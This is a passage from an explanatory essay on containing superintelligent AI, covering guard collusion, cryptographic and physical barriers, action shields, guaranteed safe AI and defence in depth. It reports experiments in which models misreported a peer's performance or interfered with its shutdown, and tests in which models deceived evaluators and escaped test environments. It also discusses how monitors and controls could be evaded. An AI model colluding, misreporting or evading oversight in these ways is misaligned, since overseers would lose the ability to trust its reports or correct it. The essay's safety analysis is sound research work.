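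Variety among the guard systems matters more than their number. Suppose 20 systems review a plan, and each has a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 20 join is only about 12 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is still 90 per cent. Even models from different companies may be less independent than they look, since developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods.

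AI systems with different goals can still have a common interest. A system that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make money could both gain by escaping human control and dividing the world's computers between them.

Carlsmith calls reliance on untrusted AI labour "extremely dicey". People need superhuman guards because they cannot recognise all of a superintelligence's strategies, but those strategies may include colluding with the guards. People would then need superhuman help to detect the collusion, which returns them to the original problem.

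Carlsmith thinks precautions against collusion could make a takeover harder, but he would not depend on them. People can plant examples of bad behaviour to see whether a guard reports them, and they can use other AIs to look for ways systems might coordinate. A superintelligence might then have to collude successfully on the first attempt, without communicating.

Carlsmith suggests that people could also offer an AI a reward or an amnesty if it reports collusion and supplies evidence they can check. This would give each conspirator a reason to betray the others, as Drexler's argument requires. But the AI has to believe the offer, and people have made false offers to AIs before. Other conspirators might offer more, and an AI that expected to take over could take the reward for itself. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewards for weaker systems that have little chance of seizing power.

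A guard without goals would have no reason to accept a bribe, so Bengio's and Drexler's ideas could work well together. But the 2026 proof covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it extends to several that interact.

### Do current models collude?

AI systems have protected one another in experiments. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave leading models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model being shut down. Some models misreported the other model's performance or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. We could not rely on an AI guard that exaggerated another system's good behaviour in this way.

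In other controlled tests, according to Be Giant, leading models have deceived their evaluators, manoeuvred to avoid shutdown, and escaped their test environments to hack into other organisations. A model that can break out of a test environment might also find a way to reach other models, which is a warning for any plan that relies on keeping AI systems from communicating. These tests are not evidence that models collude, however.

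Potter and colleagues did not test Drexler's proposal, which relies on many systems with varied, opposing jobs. The models they tested were not designed as guards and may have been imitating examples of loyalty from human writing.

These findings are stronger evidence about current training methods than about superintelligence in general. They show that an AI does not need superhuman ability to protect another AI against people's wishes, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it if it had a motive. A system trained differently might have no such motive, but testing could not easily confirm this because, as Bengio and colleagues note, some models can already tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Tests can therefore expose guards that collude, but guards that behave well may only have recognised the test.

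## Which barriers do not depend on the attacker's intelligence?

An AI guard must be both loyal and capable, and people cannot easily confirm either. Some barriers require neither loyalty nor capability because they depend on mathematics or physics. The clearest examples come from cryptography, the study of how to protect information from an adversary.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message STAY, and they have already met to agree on the random key KBXE. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, subtracting 26 from any total above 25. She sends the result, CUXC. Bob subtracts the key and recovers STAY.

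An eavesdropper could try every possible key on CUXC. These are four of the results:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| KBXE | STAY |
| QGCY | MOVE |
| VQMN | HELP |
| XMGY | FIRE |

Decrypting CUXC with each of the 456,976 possible keys produces every possible four-letter message exactly once. Since all the keys are equally likely, nothing in CUXC favours one message over another. If the eavesdropper gave STAY a 70 per cent chance and MOVE a 30 per cent chance before seeing CUXC, those are still the right probabilities afterwards.

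A superintelligence may be better than a person at guessing what Alice would write, but seeing CUXC does not improve its guess. It learns only that she sent four letters and when she sent them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the one-time pad has this property. He also proved that any cipher with this property needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

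The proof assumes that the key is random, stays secret and is used only once. In the 1940s a Soviet agency issued some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of many secret messages.

Secrecy also does not prevent tampering. An attacker who correctly guesses that CUXC means STAY can work out the key and replace the message with another. Alice can guard against this by adding a check number calculated from the message and a second secret key. With a suitable method, a forger has at most a fixed chance of producing a valid check number, such as one in a million, regardless of intelligence.

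### Dividing a secret among several people

Anyone who holds the key to a one-time pad can give it away. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, means that no single person has to hold the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each receive a share. Any three can recover the key, but two who pool their shares learn nothing about it.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the secret is 7, and all the arithmetic takes place on a clock numbered from 0 to 12, so that 13 counts as 0 and 15 counts as 2. The person who sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 2 and 1, and gives person number *x* the share

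7 + 2*x* + *x*².

The five shares are 10, 2, 9, 5 and 3. Each group of three has its own formula for recovering the secret. The first three people multiply the first share by 3, subtract 3 times the second, and add the third:

3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 9 = 33, which is 7 on the clock.

If only the first two people cooperate, they know that the secret is 24 plus the third share. But that share could be any of the 13 numbers on the clock, and each would give a different secret, so all 13 secrets are still equally likely. Real schemes work the same way with a much larger prime number in place of 13.

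An AI that wanted the secret would therefore have to obtain three shares, and the secret would survive if two people lost theirs. A 5-of-5 scheme would force the AI to obtain all five, but then the loss of any share would destroy the secret. Under either scheme, the holders must eventually combine their shares on a computer, and an AI that controls that computer learns the secret without persuading anyone.

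### Ciphers that rest on unproved hardness

Few people use one-time pads, because encrypting a terabyte of data takes a terabyte of key, which somebody has to deliver by a safe route. Most systems reuse a short key instead. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

With a short key, a long encrypted message usually contains enough information to identify both the key and the message. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key until one produced sensible text. The cipher is secure only if there is no practical way to find the key, which nobody has proved for AES or any similar cipher. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, there would be a fast method of breaking all these ciphers.

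Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that computational hardness is a more reliable guide to what an AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. This works well where someone has proved a problem hard. For most ciphers, though, "hard" means that clever people have tried and failed to break them, so the evidence still depends partly on how intelligent those people were.

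Recent results have weakened that evidence. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) stated that language models could find mistakes in cryptographic software but could not attack the underlying mathematics. Four months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of its models had found mathematical weaknesses in two algorithms.

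Anthropic's Mythos model took 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that is meant to resist quantum computers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Experts had studied HAWK for more than two years, and the researcher in charge was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography. The model also sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing.

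Neither result threatens a system in use. The attack on HAWK recovered keys for a version meant as a challenge, and the attack on AES covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impractical amount of data, as SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reported. But if a current model can find in days what experts had missed for years, the experts' failure to break a cipher is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail too.

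Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing ciphers that many people have attacked. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that the best human analysts spent decades studying a few standards such as AES and left many newer designs under-analysed.

A system can also fail even when the problem it is built on remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search for flaws and found that eight published cryptographic designs did not deliver what their designers claimed. In each case the flaw was in how the design used the hard problem.

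According to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a single break in a widely used cipher affects every system that uses it and may also expose past systems. An AI could store encrypted messages now and read them once it had found a better way to break the cipher. This would not work on messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad.

### How much energy would it take to try every key?

Physics limits an attacker who has no better method than trying keys. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

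A conventional computer that counts through the keys must overwrite at least one bit at each step. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.16 × 10^77, so the minimum energy for counting through them is

(1.16 × 10^77) × (2.9 × 10^−21 joules) ≈ 3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. Counting to 2^256 would therefore take all the energy it produces in about 3 × 10^22 years, which is about two trillion times the age of the universe. Testing each key would take even more energy.

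The minimum energy depends heavily on key length. For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives about 10^18 joules, roughly the electricity Britain uses in a year. Real computers need far more than this minimum, but the thermodynamic limit alone would not protect a 128-bit key from a superintelligence with large resources.

The estimate also leaves out several ways of avoiding a brute-force search, most importantly a better algorithm. Consider a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has about 4 × 10^26 keys, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need around 13 billion years to try them all. People solve such ciphers quickly in newspaper puzzles because they don't have to try every key. They can start by guessing that the most common letter in the puzzle probably stands for E.

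A modest improvement in search speed would not matter much for a 256-bit key. Searching 800 times faster would reduce the energy needed only from about 3 × 10^56 to 4 × 10^53 joules. The danger is a method that avoids the search altogether, as the newspaper reader does, and the energy estimate doesn't show whether one exists.

A quantum computer can search for a key in fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, which is 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key. A quantum computer running a billion billion steps a second would still take around ten trillion years, and a million such machines would be only about a thousand times faster. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do much better if it can only test guesses. RSA is much more vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could quickly factor the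 numbers it relies on without searching through keys.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use much less energy. Nobody has built one that could search for keys on this scale, and it would still need time to try each key.

The energy estimate is therefore a guarantee only if the attacker uses a conventional computer at room temperature and has no better method than trying every key. The one-time pad needs none of these conditions, because an attacker who tried every key would get only a list of every possible message.

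### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible because there are limits on what an AI can compute, what it can learn from the information it has, and what it can do to the physical world.

The method comes from security engineering. It begins with "primitives", basic building blocks such as the one-time pad. Protocols specify how to combine the primitives, and practices keep the protocols usable by people. The threat model defines what "secure enough" means.

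In a scenario that illustrates the method, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. At first AIvan can do little more than find keys stored on a computer. The defenders add further layers of protection as AIvan becomes more capable, until it can invent new physics.

| Layer | What it relies on | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving keys offline | No link between the keys and AIvan's computers | Somebody who carries data across the gap |
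| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals | The physics of electromagnetic waves | A cable, an open door or a person |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer | A better algorithm |
| A one-time pad made from true randomness | Information theory | A stolen key, or a source that is not really random |

The final layer removes AIvan's advantage in breaking codes, but it still depends on physics to keep the key secret. New physics would not change the arithmetic of the one-time pad, but it might let AIvan read the key from a distance or predict a source of randomness that Alice and Bob thought was unpredictable.

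Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel. They argue that an AI cannot be sure of persuading someone to help it, and that each attempt adds uncertainty and may expose it. Defenders can make this route harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret among them. Experiments can test how often people resist such persuasion.

According to the paper, each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing or energy and makes the attempt more likely to be detected, even if AIvan eventually gets through. The claim about detection is plausible for attacks that involve entering a building or approaching staff. It is less plausible for codebreaking, because although a hard cipher delays AIvan, AIvan can work on a copy of an encrypted message for years without anyone noticing.

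### Objections to the RAND proposal

The commentary that compared some defenders to medieval knights objects that people have already beaten several of the safeguards in the paper. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection. Attackers who manipulate people can get round Faraday cages and cryptography. Limiting how much data an AI can send may not help either, since even a short message can do harm.

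These examples do not refute the limits themselves. Stuxnet still needed something to carry it across the gap, and manipulating the person who holds a key does not break the cipher. But the examples count heavily against a stronger claim, attributed to the paper in the commentary, that many existing safeguards against human intruders might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. A superintelligence could use any route that human attackers have used and would probably find others.

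The commentary's objection, that security reviews would be too slow if AI improved suddenly, is weaker against a barrier that rests on a fixed limit. A one-time pad does not need to improve when the AI does, so a pad set up in advance could still work after a sudden jump in the AI's ability. People would still need to review the ways around the pad repeatedly, because a new ability may open one that nobody considered.

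RAND's other work supports part of this objection. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on how safeguards would interact with them. Without that knowledge, defenders cannot be confident they have chosen the right threat model. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

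The commentary's most serious objection is that there may be too much to protect. It describes an AI that kills 1 per cent of the world's population to frighten the rest into submission. To prevent even that, people would have to secure every target on the commentary's long list, from nuclear weapons to self-driving cars. They would also have to persuade governments to pay for this, although many leaders do not yet take the danger seriously. And cryptography would not help if the AI invented a new kind of weapon or diverted a large object in space towards the Earth.

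This objection is difficult to answer because a cryptographic barrier protects only what people can lock with a secret. Engineers can build a missile that will not launch without a code, but a code will not stop someone from poisoning a reservoir. The commentary still describes the approach as worth pursuing, partly because nobody has proved that it fails under every threat model.

### What these barriers protect

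A one-time pad protects a message from when Alice encrypts it until Bob decrypts it. It gives no protection if AIvan can see Alice's screen or persuade Bob to forward what he has read. It also doesn't improve their decisions. If AIvan has convinced Alice that an attack is under way, she may send a disastrous order even though the message stays secret.

Secret sharing gives more protection against manipulation, because the AI has to win over several people. But three shareholders who all rely on the same false report may willingly combine their shares of the secret.

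Physical limits can sometimes protect an outcome directly. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* proposes enforcing safety bounds with physics rather than software. One reason is an information-theoretic argument that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. For example, a pump physically limited to one litre an hour cannot deliver two, whatever program controls it. The engineers do not have to define harm for the pump's software, but they still have to know that one litre an hour is safe and that the AI cannot get hold of another pump.

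### What isolation costs

Isolation works similarly, by removing the physical means of sending a signal. A data diode, for example, is a link that carries data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with nothing that could send light back. If the diode points towards an AI, the AI can receive information about the world but cannot reply through the link. If it points away, the AI can send answers but cannot receive new questions through the link.

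RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that use data diodes, strict separation between the system's parts, and mathematically verified components. According to the report, existing technology is enough to build them. The aim is to protect AI models from governments that want to steal or alter them, so the design assumes an attacker outside the building. Defending against the AI inside would also require controlling what the model sends out.

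Security restrictions make these centres much less useful, even for their intended purpose. They have few connections, their software stays fixed, and few people can enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they are unsuitable for many other uses. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes a similar pattern for companies' research secrets, where stronger protection requires increasingly isolated systems and facilities.

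An AI that can send only *n* bits can choose among at most 2^*n* messages, however intelligent it is. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, allow 1,024 combinations. Acting on the answers could still be dangerous, but people could in principle examine and plan for every combination in advance, and refuse to ask a question if any answer would be too risky.

People cannot prepare for every possible message when they want a longer, more useful answer, such as the design of a new drug. If the design takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible messages. People are asking the AI because they don't know which design will work, so they would have to check the answer they receive before acting on it.

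## Can an AI's actions be proved safe before they are carried out?

People who ask an AI for a design or plan can require a proof that acting on it is safe. Such proofs are practical when the AI controls something simple, such as the valve on a water tank. They become much harder as the AI's actions affect more of the world, because someone first has to describe that part of the world mathematically.

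### How to block an unsafe action

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. It may have to try a dangerous action to discover that the action is dangerous. To prevent this, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, put a program between the AI and its environment that stops unsafe actions. They call the program a shield, but "action shield" is clearer here because it is only one kind of barrier. Engineers build it in four steps:

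1. They write a model of the environment, which lists everything that each action might lead to in each state.
2. They specify which states are unsafe.
3. A computer works out from which states it is always possible to stay safe, whatever the environment does.
4. The action shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

Suppose an AI drives a delivery robot along a mountain route with five possible states. The robot starts in the depot, and the only unsafe state is the ravine.

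| Where the robot is | If it goes forward | If it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Road | Stays in the depot |
| Road | Slope | Depot |
| Slope | Ice | Road, or the ice if its wheels slip |
| Ice | Ravine | Slope, or the ravine if its wheels slip |

The computer starts with the four states outside the ravine. It removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set, then repeats the check on the remaining states.

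- In the first round it removes the ice, because the robot might fall into the ravine whichever way it goes.
- In the second round it removes the slope, because either action might put the robot on the ice.
- In the third round it removes nothing. The robot can go back from the road to the depot and stay there.

The depot and the road are therefore the states from which the robot can always stay safe. In these states, the action shield has to block only going forward from the road. The slope itself is harmless, and the robot would usually get back from it, but nobody can guarantee that.

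Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Water may flow in at up to two litres a second, possibly with none flowing out. Opening the valve could therefore add six litres, so the action shield blocks it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

### Why the AI's intelligence does not matter

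The robot starts in the depot, and every permitted action from the depot or the road leaves it in one of those two states. This proves that it never reaches the ravine, however many steps it takes.

This argument does not depend on how the AI chooses its actions. If a superintelligence took over the robot, the same action would still be blocked. People would not have to predict what it would do, because the proof covers every action in the model. The halting problem is not an obstacle, because the model has finitely many states and the computation always finishes.

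An action shield is thus a wall in the sense used earlier, and the matching claim does not apply to it. But the AI behind it may not have learned to be safe. In one version of the method, when the AI picks an unsafe action, the action shield substitutes a safe one and the AI receives the reward for the safe action, so it has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the action shield in place after training, and people would have to do the same for as long as a superintelligence was running.

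A strict action shield can also be too cautious. Suppose the robot's wheels slip only once in a thousand attempts. If it goes onto the slope and then always tries to come back, it has about a one in a million chance of falling into the ravine before it reaches the road. Engineers might accept that risk for an important delivery. The computer scientist Bettina Könighofer and others have developed probabilistic shields that allow such actions.

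But if the robot makes a million such trips, its chance of ending up in the ravine is about 63 per cent. An AI trying to crash the robot could keep volunteering for deliveries. Designers therefore need to limit the total probability of harm as well as the risk of each trip. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is a recent attempt to guarantee probabilistic safety in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models like the robot's table with a probability attached to each result.

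### From a robot to the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for much more powerful AI. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- **Specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

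In the robot's case, the table is the world model, the ban on the ravine is the specification, and the computation in rounds is the verifier. Developers can build the AI itself in any way, and nobody has to understand its internals.

The main argument for proving safety in advance is that tests cannot give enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports using theory as well as tests, but bridges do not have to withstand something that looks for their weak points, as defences against a superintelligence would.

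In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call provable safety the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world, so people could let an AI run any computation but require a safety proof for each action it recommends, as in proof-carrying code.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave the toy example of a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it as an ordinary program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. Tegmark also proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence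 without quantitative safety bounds, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

### What happened to ARIA's gatekeeper

David Dalrymple took these ideas to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has been running since mid-2024. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI run critical systems, such as a power grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade people to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

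ARIA has since dropped that plan. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI improved faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

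The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to contain AI agents. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones will run to completion. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

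Neither of Ammann's reasons is a mathematical objection to gatekeepers. But the best-funded attempt to demonstrate a gatekeeper has changed direction without succeeding, and the larger claims for guaranteed safe AI remain untested.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most uses. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, according to the call for proposals for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme (2026). That is about 340 lines per person per year.

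AI has made proofs much easier to find. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models received 12,504 specifications and had to write a program for each, with a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three systems for writing verified programs.

The results also extend to software that people use. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data.

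People do not have to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a small program can check every step. Dalrymple says proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the checker must be free of errors, and an AI searching for proofs might find a mistake in the checker instead. Ammann lists proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

Faster proofs do not make it easier to decide what to prove. The property proved for zlib would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, because the property does not require compression. People would notice that omission immediately, but they might miss a similar one in a specification of what a superintelligence may do to the world.

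Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these most carefully. If an untrusted AI helps to write the world model, it could leave out the route it intends to use. A proof checker would not detect this, because the proof could be correct for the model as written. This is probably why Ammann leaves open how far the approach depends on AI systems being aligned.

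### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues are explicit that their proof holds only while the environment behaves as their model allows. If it ever does something the model rules out, their calculation moves to a "paradise state" in which the action shield counts as having won. This is mathematically reasonable, since an action shield can't be expected to handle events its designers declared impossible. But if the ice actually extended as far as the road, the robot could slide into the ravine without contradicting the proof.

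Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this problem will be severe outside simple settings, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which would be very hard to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says one proposal would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

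In his reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He thought the limited use of formal methods so far was weak evidence about the future, because AI systems will soon be much better at mathematics and people will face much more powerful adversaries. This is a good answer to the complaint that proofs take too much work, but a weaker one to the complaint about data, because the effect of a new molecule on a human cell has to be measured, however good an AI is at mathematics.

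Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof establishes that the AI is safe for *n* steps in the model. The probability that it is safe in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in a thousand, the AI has at least a 37 per cent chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance would require an ε of about one in 100,000. These numbers are useful only if ε still holds when an AI is looking for the model's mistakes. For example, a weather model might be wrong on one day in a thousand, but an AI that knew which days those were could wait until one of them to act.

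One argument that such proofs are possible is that an AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. But the verifier needs a more complete model than the AI does, because it must account for every plan the AI might choose before the AI starts. The AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, and it can correct its mistakes as it goes along.

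Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct, and it is an advantage over hoping that tests have covered everything, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. They also acknowledge that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells as well as on physical laws.

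Engineers can also watch for signs that a model has failed. Ammann's plans include monitors that compare observations with the model and report any mismatch. The engineers could then switch to a simpler backup controller. As with Ashby's thermostat, this works only if the first error is small enough to leave time for a response.

### Harm that resists definition

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm may depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so the verifier would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but people would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes, which is difficult with current models. The word "harm" is also vague, and reasonable people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been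 harmed.

They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets ranks near the bottom. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, rank higher. A complete statement of everything people might want in every situation ranks highest, but nobody knows how to write one.

Engineers can often write a specification that limits something easier to measure than harm. A specification for medical research might limit the health risk of the molecules an AI proposes, and one for a robot might limit its speed near people. Such rules can be precise and useful, but as with the pump limited to one litre an hour, somebody has to establish that obeying the rule prevents the harm. The verifier can do this only if the world model already includes the connection between what the rule limits and the harm.

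People's behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things that people might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case, just as the robot's table allows for wheels that may or may not slip. This avoids having to predict anyone's choices. But if the range is wide, very few of the AI's actions can be proved safe. For example, if a reader might do anything with a piece of advice, hardly any advice can be proved harmless.

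### Too many states

The robot has five states, and the calculation for the water tank has 602. If one AI controlled ten such tanks, a computer that had to consider every combination would have to deal with 602^10 states, or about 6 × 10^27. A model of a city would have far more.

Engineers can reduce this number in several ways. If the tanks do not affect one another, ten separate action shields need only 6,020 states in total. Engineers can also leave details that do not affect safety out of the model, such as the colour of the tank or the price of the water. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that how hard it is to build an action shield depends on this simplified model, not on how complex the full environment is.

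*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) develops a third method, which examines only the near future while the AI is running. This greatly reduces the number of states to check at once, but looking only a few steps ahead can allow an action that makes later harm unavoidable. If the robot's controller looked only one step ahead, it would allow the robot onto the slope, because no single step leads from the slope to the ravine.

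Simplifying the model also makes an action shield stricter. If engineers treated the road and the slope as one state, a robot in that state might be on the slope, so the computer would have to remove the state. The robot could then never leave the depot. To get more use out of the AI, engineers have to put detail back into the model, which increases the number of states again.

### Routes outside the model

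A world model can be accurate about everything it contains and still omit a way for the AI to cause harm. The robot's table, for example, doesn't include hacking the depot's computer or persuading an engineer to switch off the action shield. It also relies on the robot's sensors to report its location correctly. If an AI could make the sensors report that the robot was on the road when it was on the ice, the action shield would apply the wrong rule.

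In an online comment, Omohundro says that self-driving cars could each obey every traffic rule while a fleet of them blocked the roads for extortion. He argues that manufacturers need formal models at every level, from the hardware to society, and certificates that a machine can check. This would deal with any threat included in the models. But each new level adds more states to model, and the higher levels include people.

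Cybersecurity is the most promising area for a complete model, because an attack over a network consists entirely of data. ARIA argues that if engineers prove a program can never behave in unintended ways, an attacker will have no flaw to exploit. There is some practical evidence for this. In a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Those attackers were human, so their failure is only weak evidence about a superintelligence. The proof is better evidence, provided that its assumptions were correct.

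ARIA's claim doesn't cover attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would therefore not stop the attacks that cause the other 60 to 70 per cent, and attackers who could no longer break the software would have more reason to use those routes. A specification can also be incomplete, a threat model can miss real routes of attack, and assumptions can fail in use, so ARIA plans to pay an independent team to attack the verified systems.

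### A water tank and a government

All these problems are manageable for a water tank and serious for an AI that advises a government.

| | Controlling a water tank | Advising a government |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Opening or closing a valve | Writing any document that people can read |
| What the model must cover | Water levels and rates of flow | Ministers, voters, markets and other countries |
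| Unsafe outcomes | The tank overflows or runs dry | People disagree, and some harms take decades to appear |
| Effect of more cautious assumptions | The valve operates within a narrower range | Almost no advice passes |
| What a proof can establish | The tank never overflows if the flow stays within stated limits | Limited facts about the document, such as that its budget adds up |

Many tasks lie between these two. For example, an AI might recommend how much electricity each power station should produce, and a verifier could prove that the plan would not overload any cable if demand stayed within a stated range. The proof would be useful, though engineers would still have to judge whether the range was realistic. It would not show that the prices were fair or that nobody would attack the power stations.

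The guarantee covers only the effects that the model can reliably limit. For the tank, these include the harm that people want to prevent, but for the adviser they include only what the document contains. A verifier might confirm that a report on banking has no arithmetical errors and recommends nothing illegal, but it could not prove what would happen after the finance minister read it. Millions of reports might pass the same check, and a superintelligent adviser could choose the one most likely to persuade the minister to advance the adviser's goals.

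## Do several imperfect safeguards add up to a reliable one?

Other safeguards can back up a check that covers only part of the danger. Once a verifier has confirmed that the report on banking recommends nothing illegal, an AI monitor could look for attempts at manipulation, and an official could then decide whether the minister should read it. Engineers call this defence in depth, an arrangement in which harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Nuclear power stations work this way, with reliable equipment, instruments that detect faults, and emergency plans in case both fail.

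### What the layers have in common

Suppose three layers of defence each miss one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, so that a failure in one layer makes a failure in another no more likely, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures have the same cause, such as a power cut that turns off all three. A power cut then coincides with 5 per cent of attacks, and each layer misses about 5.3 per cent of the others. The chance that an attack gets past all three is

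0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Each layer is as good as before, but the defence as a whole is 50 times worse. A single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once is a common-cause failure.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

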